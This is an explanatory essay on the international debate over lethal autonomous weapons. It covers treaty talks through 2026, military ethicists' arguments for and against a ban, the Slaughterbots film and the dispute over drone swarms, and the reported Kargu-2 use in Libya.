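In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had also worked for a ban, invited a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They came from AI research, the military, arms control and diplomacy. According to Russell, they seemed to be making no progress until they began to consider compromises. One idea was to set a minimum weight and explosive payload for autonomous weapons, so that a treaty would ban only small ones made to kill people.

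The campaigners had a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. After an engineer in Russia devised a bullet that exploded inside its victim, the country's diplomats worried that other armies would race to copy it. They convened a group of states that banned explosive projectiles below 400 grams, and armies still observe the limit, at least roughly.

A size limit would have met most of Work's objection, because the major powers could have kept developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell considered it better than nothing, but he feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would keep pressing for a lower threshold, and that a black market would appear.

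A size limit is more attractive than most rules about software because inspectors can weigh a drone. But the proposal would have banned only autonomous small drones, and a piloted one can become autonomous through a software update. The war in Ukraine has since made it harder to win support for the idea. Both armies there now use small attack drones in enormous numbers, so the weapons that Russell most wanted to exclude are in high demand among soldiers.

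Researchers have made other proposals that stop short of a total ban. Also in 2019, Russell joined the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had long argued that robots might behave better than soldiers, and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had led the drafting of Directive 3000.09. With four other AI researchers, they published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: A Roadmapping Exercise*. They recommended a temporary moratorium, with possible exceptions, on autonomous weapons that target people. They also called for technical measures to prevent accidental escalation and research into ways of reducing harm to civilians. That people who disagreed about a permanent ban could agree on these steps suggests that at least some of their dispute was about the remedy rather than the danger.

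In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025), Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed a definition based on how AI models behave. They are concerned about weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, which can fail in unfamiliar surroundings in ways that older automatic weapons do not. They want AI researchers to take part at every stage of regulation. Their definition would help with Jenks's complaint about the Phalanx, but it would require governments to let outsiders examine how secret weapons behave.

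### Lasers, landmines and science fiction

Arms control scholars have asked why the campaign has attracted so many supporters but has not produced a treaty. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), blame a strategy copied from earlier campaigns, especially those against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. The table compares the three campaigns.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
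|---|---|---|---|
| What a ban has to define | A device built to blind people | A device that explodes when a person comes near | A function that many weapons can have |
| Victims at the start of the campaign | Very few | Thousands a year, mostly civilians | None known |
| Military value | Small | Real but disputed | Potentially very large |
| Where states negotiated | The CCW | Outside the CCW, after it failed to agree a ban | The CCW, so far without a treaty |
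| Major powers | The United States, Russia and China joined | All three stayed out | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules |

Autonomy is harder to define and to picture than landmines were. Everyone knew what a landmine was, and campaigners could show photographs of amputees. Rosert and Sauer also thought it a mistake to rely on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers, because better sensors might remove that objection. They advised campaigners to talk about human control over a function instead of a category of weapon, to put more weight on human dignity, and to consider leaving the CCW.

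Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek give a different explanation in *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), arguing that the campaign overstated the threat. The phrase "killer robots" and science-fiction imagery attracted journalists but also made the subject easier to dismiss. Russell similarly complained that newspapers kept illustrating the issue with the Terminator, which persuaded readers that the weapons were imaginary. The Russian ambassador's outburst in 2017 fits this explanation well.

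A simpler competing explanation is that powerful states refuse to give up weapons they expect to need. The table supports this in one respect, since the major powers accepted the ban on blinding lasers, which had the least military value. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland provided more recent support when they decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. These governments now thought they might need landmines, even though the weapons were as cruel as before.

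In 2017 Russia's ambassador rejected the subject of autonomous weapons as science fiction, and by 2026 its diplomats were arguing that existing humanitarian law already covers them. Russia's policy stayed the same even though its reason changed completely, so better imagery would probably not have persuaded it. The diplomats' definition now describes functions, much as Rosert and Sauer recommended, but there is still no treaty.

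State interest is an incomplete explanation, because governments can change their minds about what their interest is. The Pentagon at first resisted a ban on blinding lasers and then accepted one in 1995. In April 1996, fifteen retired American generals and admirals urged President Bill Clinton to ban anti-personnel mines, in a full-page letter in *The New York Times*. The signatories, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded coalition forces in the Gulf War, called a ban "not only humane, but also militarily responsible". Mines had killed many of the American troops they were supposed to protect, and the signatories judged that the army could do without them. Clinton refused to join the treaty banning mines the next year, mainly because of the defence of South Korea, but the letter had shown that a ban had support from military professionals as well as civilians.

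The campaign against autonomous weapons has had no letter of that weight, although some insiders have shared its worry. Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general who had worked on advanced weapons, warned in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2013 against giving robots full authority to kill. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate decisions about taking human life to machines and pledged that his company would never allow it. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable "to put robots in charge" of such decisions. In his own meetings with senior officers, Russell was struck by how seriously they took their responsibility for life and death.

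An officer can hold that view and still oppose a treaty, for the reasons Wallace and Work gave. The generals of 1996 were asking their country to give up a weapon they knew from experience and thought the country could do without. A ban on autonomous weapons would require today's officers to give up a weapon whose value they can only guess at and that an enemy may keep.

### The talks in 2026

In 2022 Russell expected diplomacy to move to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold consultations, which took place in New York the following May, but negotiations on a text stayed with the CCW.

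The CCW's expert group, chaired by the Netherlands, had a mandate from 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could draft for three years without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

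The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. As Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 countries had agreed. American and Russian diplomats had spent about 15 hours of the last day revising the text behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which draws on an investigation by *The Washington Post* and on Human Rights Watch, lists what disappeared:

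- a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably
- a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack
- a provision on ethical considerations
- references to explainability and traceability, which would help investigators find out how a system had chosen a target and who was responsible
- references to the design and development of the weapons

The report kept the statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. It also kept restrictions on systems that cannot operate within the law of armed conflict.

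Most of the deleted items covered problems AI researchers had been warning about for years. The two governments gave the newspaper no explanation. They may have had legitimate reasons for some of the cuts. There is no agreed test for "predictable", and engineers still cannot fully explain why a large neural network classifies an image as it does, so a strict rule on explainability might amount to a ban. A technical reason for deleting human review of targets is harder to find, since any army can do it by accepting slower operations. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) quotes Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch as saying that the American team included Pentagon representatives and lawyers "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". Both delegations brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and the changes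 came too fast for smaller states to follow.

Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that, despite the cuts, the remaining text was a sufficient basis for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's review conference in November launch negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

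Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, describes how the wording changed over the last two days. The majority first wanted to negotiate a "protocol", the CCW's term for a binding agreement on a particular weapon. To win over the Americans and Russians, they offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning they offered to negotiate merely "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the wording had changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" and no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

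The expert group now has until 2028 to develop its instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should bind them. The United States had argued for voluntary norms. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Tegmark complained that governments had settled for a fourteenth year of talks about the weapons.

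Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty within two years. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably begin without the United States and Russia. It could still stigmatise the weapons and discourage some manufacturers and buyers, as the landmine treaty did. It would do much less about the arms race that the researchers warned of in 2015, because the governments leading that race would not have joined the treaty.

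## Military ethicists on whether machines may kill

Philosophers of war were arguing about autonomous weapons before the campaign for a treaty began, and some helped to start it. Robert Sparrow published a case against the weapons in 2007, two years before he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Other ethicists, including some who teach military officers, think a ban would be a mistake. Unlike diplomats, ethicists don't have to consider what other governments will accept, so they can ask whether it is wrong to let a machine kill even if it works well, and whether it is wrong to forbid a machine that would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

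### Arkin's robots and Sharkey's objections

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech with funding from the US Army, made the best-known case for such a machine. "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems", published in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010, argued that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers. Arkin did not expect robots to be perfect, but he thought the human standard was low. He cited a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported hitting or kicking noncombatants, or damaging their property, when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and fewer than half of the troops would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat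 people.

A robot feels no anger. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, which is hard for a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Arkin expected robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster. They might also report crimes committed by the soldiers beside them. He hoped they would avoid the kind of error that contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the crew seem to have disregarded evidence that the plane was not attacking them. But software can also mislead a crew. The Patriot system that shot down a British jet in 2003 had classified it as a missile.

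Noel Sharkey, another founder of the committee, replied that nobody knew how to build the machine Arkin was describing. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, listed three things that robots lacked. Their sensors could detect a person but reveal little else about them. Programmers had no usable definition of a civilian, because the law defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. Robots also had no common sense. His example was the Israeli Harpy, which dives onto enemy radars but cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

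Arkin had also suggested that machines could judge proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm. Sharkey divided this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon, and software can already help a planner pick the bomb that will kill 50 children at a school instead of 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which means weighing those deaths against a military gain that can't be measured in the same units. Sharkey wanted an accountable commander to make that decision.

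Arkin's own software was a safeguard that would check a proposed attack against coded rules. It depended on other systems to identify the target correctly, and those did not exist. It also included a variable called "guilt", which rose whenever the robot was told of a violation:

if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

Once the number passes a threshold, the robot has no lethal actions open to it and stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat. He thought words like "guilt" and "compassion" would lead generals and politicians to believe the machine could reason about morality.

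In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, discussed Arkin's work and concluded that treating unmanned systems as moral reasoners "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". The board wanted commanders to concentrate on using machines ethically. It shared Sharkey's objection to describing machines this way but did not endorse his proposed ban.

Sharkey was too pessimistic about machine vision. He expected machines to achieve only limited visual discrimination, in narrow settings, within fifty years, but drones that could recognise and follow people were on sale within ten. His doubts about machines' common sense have held up better, since recognising a man with a rifle does not show whether he is a fighter or a farmer guarding his goats. Arkin's prediction is harder to judge because there is no public evidence that the autonomous drones used in Ukraine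 carry anything like his safeguard.

The two men were closer on policy than their reputations suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards, and wrote that a human must always bear responsibility for their use. He thought the weapons should work alongside soldiers in narrow situations, and that this would take considerable time to achieve. He mainly objected to a permanent ban adopted before anyone had done the research.

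### The responsibility gap

Sparrow's argument concerns what happens after a machine kills the wrong people. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. We owe this to the enemy as human beings, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.
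2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risks and the machine has since learned to act in ways they could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible for a choice that the machine made and the commander did not control.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is responsible, so it is wrong to use the machine.

Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who have enough independence to escape their commander's control but not enough understanding to deserve the blame.

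The third premise is the weakest. Armies already hold officers responsible for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk by firing. Sparrow agreed that this works for existing weapons, but thought it would become unfair as machines came to act on their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values". Yet an officer who releases a weapon without knowing what it will do can be blamed for recklessness, and the case for blame is stronger when the weapon is more unpredictable.

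This still leaves honest accidents. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen who advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, replied in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that human soldiers leave the same gap in responsibility. If a soldier makes an honest mistake about a target, the law of war crimes usually holds nobody guilty, so he thinks machines are a problem only if they make the gap larger.

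In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) points out that a mistaken strike can now result from linked errors by programmers, data labellers, software and officers. Each person involved can plausibly blame someone else. Bo does not accept that the existing accountability gap is inevitable, and wants to rethink the law of war crimes so that it covers such errors.

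A government could also name a responsible officer before each use. Navies do something similar when they dismiss a captain whose ship ran aground while he slept. Sparrow would object that imprisoning someone on that basis is unjust, and he would have a point, though dismissal is a much milder penalty. On balance, his argument supports strict rules about who is responsible for a weapon more than it supports a ban.

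His forecasts were only partly right. He took seriously the US Army's plan for a "robot army" by 2012, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. But when the programme's manager assured him that a human would approve every lethal decision, he predicted that the arrangement would not last, partly because an enemy could attack the radio link. Russian jamming has since given Ukraine that reason to make its drones more autonomous.

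### Death by algorithm

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, objected to autonomous weapons even if they never made a mistake. He held that the decision to kill is so grave that a human must make it afresh each time. He argued that a machine cannot grasp what it is taking away because it is "bloodless and without morality or mortality". In his view, "death by algorithm" (Heyns 2017) therefore violates the dignity of the person killed, even if that person is a lawful target and the machine is more accurate than a soldier.

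One reply is that nobody agrees on what dignity means. Defense One (2015) observed that people sometimes trade dignity for safety, as when they let airport staff search them. But travellers accept the search by choosing to fly, while the target of a drone has not agreed to any trade.

Heller's reply is stronger. He argues that the machine decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people chose. He also argues that soldiers don't usually look at each victim and reflect. They fire artillery at map coordinates, and sometimes shoot into places where an enemy might be hiding to see who fires back. The political theorist Elke Schwarz and the ethicist Neil Renic answered him in a 2025 symposium in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. They say that a soldier who cannot see the target still understands what it means to kill someone. Both belong to the committee that Sharkey and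 Sparrow helped to found.

A human gunner understands killing, but that does little for the person being shelled, whom the gunner has not considered as an individual. If dignity requires individual consideration, most artillery violates it too. If it requires only that someone involved understands killing, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon may meet the requirement. The dignity argument is most convincing against weapons that select people by a profile, such as their age, sex and movements, which the Red Cross's proposed prohibition would cover.

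Sparrow conceded in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the theory behind this kind of objection was weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but he still thought it strong enough to justify a prohibition. The remaining disagreement is about whether respecting the dignity of the dead justifies risking more civilian deaths. Anyone who would reject the weapons whatever the results must accept that risk. Heller finds this position indefensible, and he reads Sparrow as someone who would change his mind if the machines proved to be better.

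### The quarrel over the 2015 letter

Jai Galliott, an Australian researcher on military robots, had supported both Sharkey's committee and the campaign. Two days after AI researchers published their open letter in July 2015, he called it "misguided and perhaps even reckless". Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, argued that no robot really kills without human intervention, because people design and deploy every one, and that navies already use such weapons safely against missiles. He also argued that the signatories really feared thinking robots, which he said would never exist, and that "bad guys" ignore treaties anyway. He wanted regulation that confined the weapons to narrow circumstances.

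Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had helped to publish the letter, answered each point in The Conversation. He said that a Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas could identify and kill people without human intervention. This did not fully answer Galliott's point that humans are responsible for building and switching on the gun. The example was also doubtful, because a Samsung spokesman had said in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically. Walsh's other replies were stronger. The letter exempted defensive weapons and never mentioned sentient machines, and bans on landmines and blinding lasers had reduced their use even though some states did not join.

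Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott had ignored the letter's warning of an arms race and had not explained where the development he welcomed would lead.

Sean Welsh, who studied robot ethics in New Zealand, refused to sign for a different reason. He thought AI researchers should work on problems such as telling civilians from soldiers because they were well placed to solve them. He rejected the letter's suggestion that weapons would "tarnish" the field, since Alan Turing had built codebreaking machines for use in war. In The Conversation, he advised researchers to read the Australian military's manual on the law of war, find out which duties a machine could perform, and let experiments guide policy. This would produce better evidence than either side had, but it would also improve the weapons, and Welsh had no plan for keeping the research from people who would leave out the ethics.

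Two French researchers and an American philosopher criticized the letter's concepts in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018). They found its idea of autonomy obscure and preferred to ask which functions a weapon automates and how it shares authority with an operator. In their view, the real change was that a soldier used to aim at a particular target, whereas an autonomous weapon receives an abstract description and attacks whatever fits it. This account is more useful than the letter's, and it explains why the quality of the description matters so much.

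They also disputed the letter's history, arguing that gunpowder and nuclear weapons increased firepower, while autonomy mostly increases the distance between soldier and target. Nor, they said, had chemists shunned chemical weapons, since French and German chemists invented many of them during the First World War. But the three were wrong to say that Directive 3000.09 had imposed a ten-year American moratorium. The directive required senior officials to review some weapons but did not forbid them.

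Ganascia and colleagues doubted that autonomous weapons were feasible within a few years. They also found it implausible that these weapons would both start an arms race among major powers and become as common as Kalashnikovs, because technology that only rich states could develop would not quickly become cheap. The war in Ukraine has undermined this second objection, since manufacturers there build attack drones from commercial parts and two large armies are racing to improve them. On feasibility, they were right to expect that software would struggle to tell a child soldier from a child playing at war, but an army willing to accept the mistakes can field the weapons without solving that problem.

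### What the service academies made of it

Arkin's claim reached military teachers early. The Naval Postgraduate School in California, which educates American officers, invited him to lecture on his design. In 2015 a British officer, Wing Commander James Beldon, won first place in an essay competition with *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems: Warfare's Best Humanitarian Hope?* (Beldon 2015). He was an intelligence specialist who had flown on operations in the Balkans, Afghanistan and Iraq.

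George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, worked with both camps, writing with Arkin on how to govern military robots and commenting on a draft of Sharkey's attack. Like Sharkey, he rejected the idea of an ethical robot, arguing that armies need machines to be safe and reliable, not moral. Unlike Sharkey, he favoured agreed professional norms over a ban. He set out this view in *Automated Warfare* (2014), where he also noted that most of the debate had been about remotely piloted aircraft. Such norms do little to restrain armed forces that don't already want to follow them.

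Bradley Strawser of the Naval Postgraduate School had argued that armies could be obliged to use drones to protect their own people. In 2015 he and two other philosophers, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, nevertheless argued that autonomous weapons are morally flawed. They said that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, and that even a machine that always chose correctly would not choose for the right reasons. This difference is real but perhaps small, because a prisoner also survives when a soldier spares him for a poor reason, such as fear of a court martial.

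Deane-Peter Baker, who teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy, compared autonomous weapons to mercenaries and to animals trained for war in his 2022 book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* Armies have long used both, even though they distrust mercenaries' motives and cannot hold animals legally responsible. Baker took the worries about control, accountability and dignity seriously, but concluded that even together they do not justify a ban. Shannon French, who taught at the US Naval Academy before moving to a civilian university, has been more concerned with the people involved. In 2022, she and Lisa Lindsay proposed that AI generate options for commanders and leave the choice to them.

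These writers took up Arkin's comparison with real soldiers and, in Lucas's case, corrected his language. They gave much less attention to the spread of cheap weapons, which AI researchers considered the most urgent danger. The ethics of war is mostly about how a responsible soldier should act, and teaching it to officers offers no obvious way to restrain a warlord.

### Would a ban cost civilian lives?

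Heller has made the fullest recent case against a ban. It has four premises: machines should be compared with soldiers as they really are; machines will come to obey the law better than soldiers in at least some settings; better obedience means fewer civilian deaths; and a ban would keep machines out of those settings too. If all four hold, more civilians will die with a ban than without one.

He draws on psychology to support the first premise, arguing that stress, lack of sleep, stereotypes and overconfidence distort soldiers' judgement, and that training does little to correct this in combat. Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are flawed but accuse him of comparing them with an ideal machine. Bo adds that nobody has good statistics on how often soldiers pick the wrong target, which makes any comparison difficult.

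On the second premise, Heller argues that much of the law depends on things a camera can record. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and he surrenders by raising his hands. Schwarz and Renic checked some of the evidence that machines can recognise such things. One figure, 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, came from a company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls.

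Even a machine that really is 95 per cent accurate could be disastrous. Suppose a town has 990 civilians and 10 fighters, and the machine classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would identify nine or ten of the fighters but also mark about 50 civilians as fighters, so roughly five of every six people it selected would be civilians. The same error rate would do far less harm at sea, where almost everything on the radar may be a warship.

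In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepted that corporate claims deserve suspicion. In 2023 he had written that it was "only a matter of time" before machines obeyed the law better than soldiers. He now said this prediction might prove wrong and that machines might never be good enough for close fighting in cities, though he expected them to do well sooner in the air and at sea. He put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and promised to join the campaign for a ban if machines could not meet the standard.

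The third premise faces an objection that does not depend on technology. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that strict obedience to the law could itself conflict with the law's humanitarian spirit. The law generally allows soldiers to kill an enemy who is asleep or running away, but they sometimes choose not to. Arkin cited a study from the Second World War in which 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy. Historians doubt that figure, but if soldiers hold back at all, replacing them with obedient machines would remove a restraint that the law does not require. Heller answers that mercy can have bad consequences, and that soldiers who feel the emotions behind it also feel fear and anger.

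The objection Heller considers most persuasive is that a democracy's leaders may go to war more readily if machines spare its soldiers, and perhaps foreign civilians as well. A weapon that halved the civilian deaths in each war would save no civilian lives overall if there were twice as many wars. Heller replies that most modern weapons have made leaders readier to go to war, which is true but does not make the extra wars less deadly.

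The fourth premise depends on the wording of the ban. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* criticizes supporters of a ban for mostly ignoring the possible moral gains. Arkin's moratorium would have allowed for those gains, because it would have ended once the weapons met the standard. A ban limited to weapons that target people would also permit the air and sea systems that Heller thinks are most promising.

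Bo's deeper criticism is that comparing humans with machines misses how armies fight, because they mostly combine people with software. She cites a report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Heller replies that we want humans in the loop only when we cannot trust the machine. An officer with 20 seconds has no way to find out whether the machine is trustworthy. Someone would have to measure the system's errors beforehand, in conditions close to those of the battle, and armed forces rarely let outsiders see such results.

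## The film Slaughterbots and the argument over drone swarms

Stuart Russell's main argument against autonomous weapons was about numbers, and officials kept missing it. At a 2016 meeting at West Point, the US Army's academy, a senior defence official told him that experts had ruled out any risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, which was not what Russell had been warning about. He recalls in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that he gave up on articles and slides and decided to make a short film that nobody could misunderstand.

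The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark helped to found, paid for *Slaughterbots*, which runs for just under eight minutes. Russell wrote a one-page outline, and Space Digital, a production company in Manchester, replaced most of it. In the film, the head of an arms company releases a palm-sized quadcopter on stage, and it finds a dummy's head and blasts a hole in it. He tells his audience that a $25 million order would kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder university students and members of the US Congress.

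The film premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017, and by Russell's count people have watched it about 75 million times. The drones were entirely computer-generated, but many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real.

### A million drones in a container

Russell used Google as an example to explain why one person could launch any number of autonomous weapons. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the company can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer. An attacker with autonomous weapons could similarly kill more people just by buying more hardware.

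In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a million of them packed into a shipping container. They would barely fit, since a forty-foot container has about 67 cubic centimetres per drone, with no room for packaging. Swiss government researchers tested a three-gram charge on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

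Russell thought such a swarm would be more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb. It could kill all the men in a city, or one ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. An attacker could also raise the death toll gradually from ten to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line.

He told Crowder that the technology needed engineering but no new research. He said that within months his group could probably build a quadcopter that would enter a building, recognise a particular person and hand them a rose. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce an armed version in less than two years.

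### Scharre's reply

Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger, responded a month after the premiere in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), published by CNAS, the Washington think tank where he worked. He wrote that the film was excellent propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions in the plot, calling them questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful", as quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018).

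Scharre saw no good reason to expect governments to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, replied in January 2018 that they still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction. Their argument shows that a government could use the drones this way, but not that it would want to.

Scharre disputed the claim that there is no defence against small drones. He said the US government was already working on ways to jam, hack, burn and shoot them down, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. The film shows larger drones blowing holes in walls to let the small ones through, but he said several layers of defence would deal with that. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure against a large swarm, though he admitted he had no access to classified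 work. A Navy laser could shoot down one fairly large drone at a time. Defensive swarms might work, but only if they were already in place almost everywhere an attack might come. Chicken wire can protect a barracks much more easily than a crowd at a bus stop, so Scharre's answer was better for soldiers than for the civilians in the film.

Scharre thought governments could mostly keep military weapons from terrorists. But he thought nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, so a treaty would not help. Russell agreed that small groups would be able to make a few, but said they might as well fly those by hand. He wanted a treaty to prevent mass production, as the ban on chemical weapons does even though the recipes are easy to find. Under it, drone makers would have to check their customers' identities and report large orders.

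Scharre doubted that terrorists could launch large, coordinated attacks. A contributor to a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, argues that a group would need engineers, money, time and a factory, and that no terrorist group today is as sophisticated as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the weapons in the film, because they are quite discriminating in choosing targets. He had a good point about the assassination scenes, since a person who gives a drone one senator's face has arguably already chosen the target. A ban on machines that choose whom to kill might not cover that drone, but a ban on all autonomous weapons that attack people probably would.

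In his last contribution, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agree about what is technically possible can still disagree about what institutions will do with it. Thirteen homemade drones had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and he predicted that non-state groups would carry out more and larger drone attacks, eventually with drones that cooperate. He did not expect these attacks to reach the scale of a weapon of mass destruction.

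Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, accepted the film's warning but wanted a different remedy. He called for public research into defences that cities and police forces could use, since they could not rely on secret military equipment.

### Why both sides listened to Scharre

Scharre had led a reconnaissance team in Iraq and Afghanistan before he worked on Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, so officers could hardly dismiss him as an outsider. He agreed with computer scientists about the technology, which made it hard for them to accuse him of misunderstanding it. He disagreed with Russell about armies, terrorists and governments, subjects on which he had more relevant experience than Russell did.

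People with opposite views on a ban have used Scharre's work. Robert Marks, the engineering professor who wrote the Mind Matters article, favours developing military AI and said the film-makers should have consulted experts like him. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, cites Scharre's warnings in *The military, AI, and why it's time to worry*.

The Future of Life Institute, which had paid for the film, invited Scharre onto its *AI Alignment Podcast* in 2020. He explained the case for a ban by comparing autonomous weapons to landmines. An army can lay mines lawfully if it marks and later clears them, but many armies scattered them from the air, so other governments decided that armies could not be trusted with them. Scharre called the same argument about autonomous weapons "pretty reasonable and defensible", though he did not adopt it. He also took seriously the danger that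 a dictator could use machines that would never refuse to fire on a crowd.

### Two less careful dismissals

Thomas Callender of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, called the film "sensationalist" and part of a "shock campaign". In *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*, Callender (2017) argued, as Sam Wallace had in 2015, that only law-abiding countries would obey a ban. He also wrote that the film's drones seemed to respect the legal principle of distinction, because they killed only the people their controllers had selected. He confused accuracy with legality, because the students and politicians killed in the film are civilians.

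Even Callender, one of the film's harshest American critics, agreed with Russell that the technology was already available. This contradicted the Russian ambassador's estimate of 25 or 30 years. Scharre had also called the film "science fiction", but he was talking about its plot.

### Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a report on the Libyan civil war that seemed to prove the ambassador wrong. The panel described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when troops of the UN-backed government drove back forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The government side had the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter about the size of a dinner plate that carries roughly 1.4 kilograms of explosive.

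Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, hosted by the Red Cross, reprints the passage, according to which uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops. The autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

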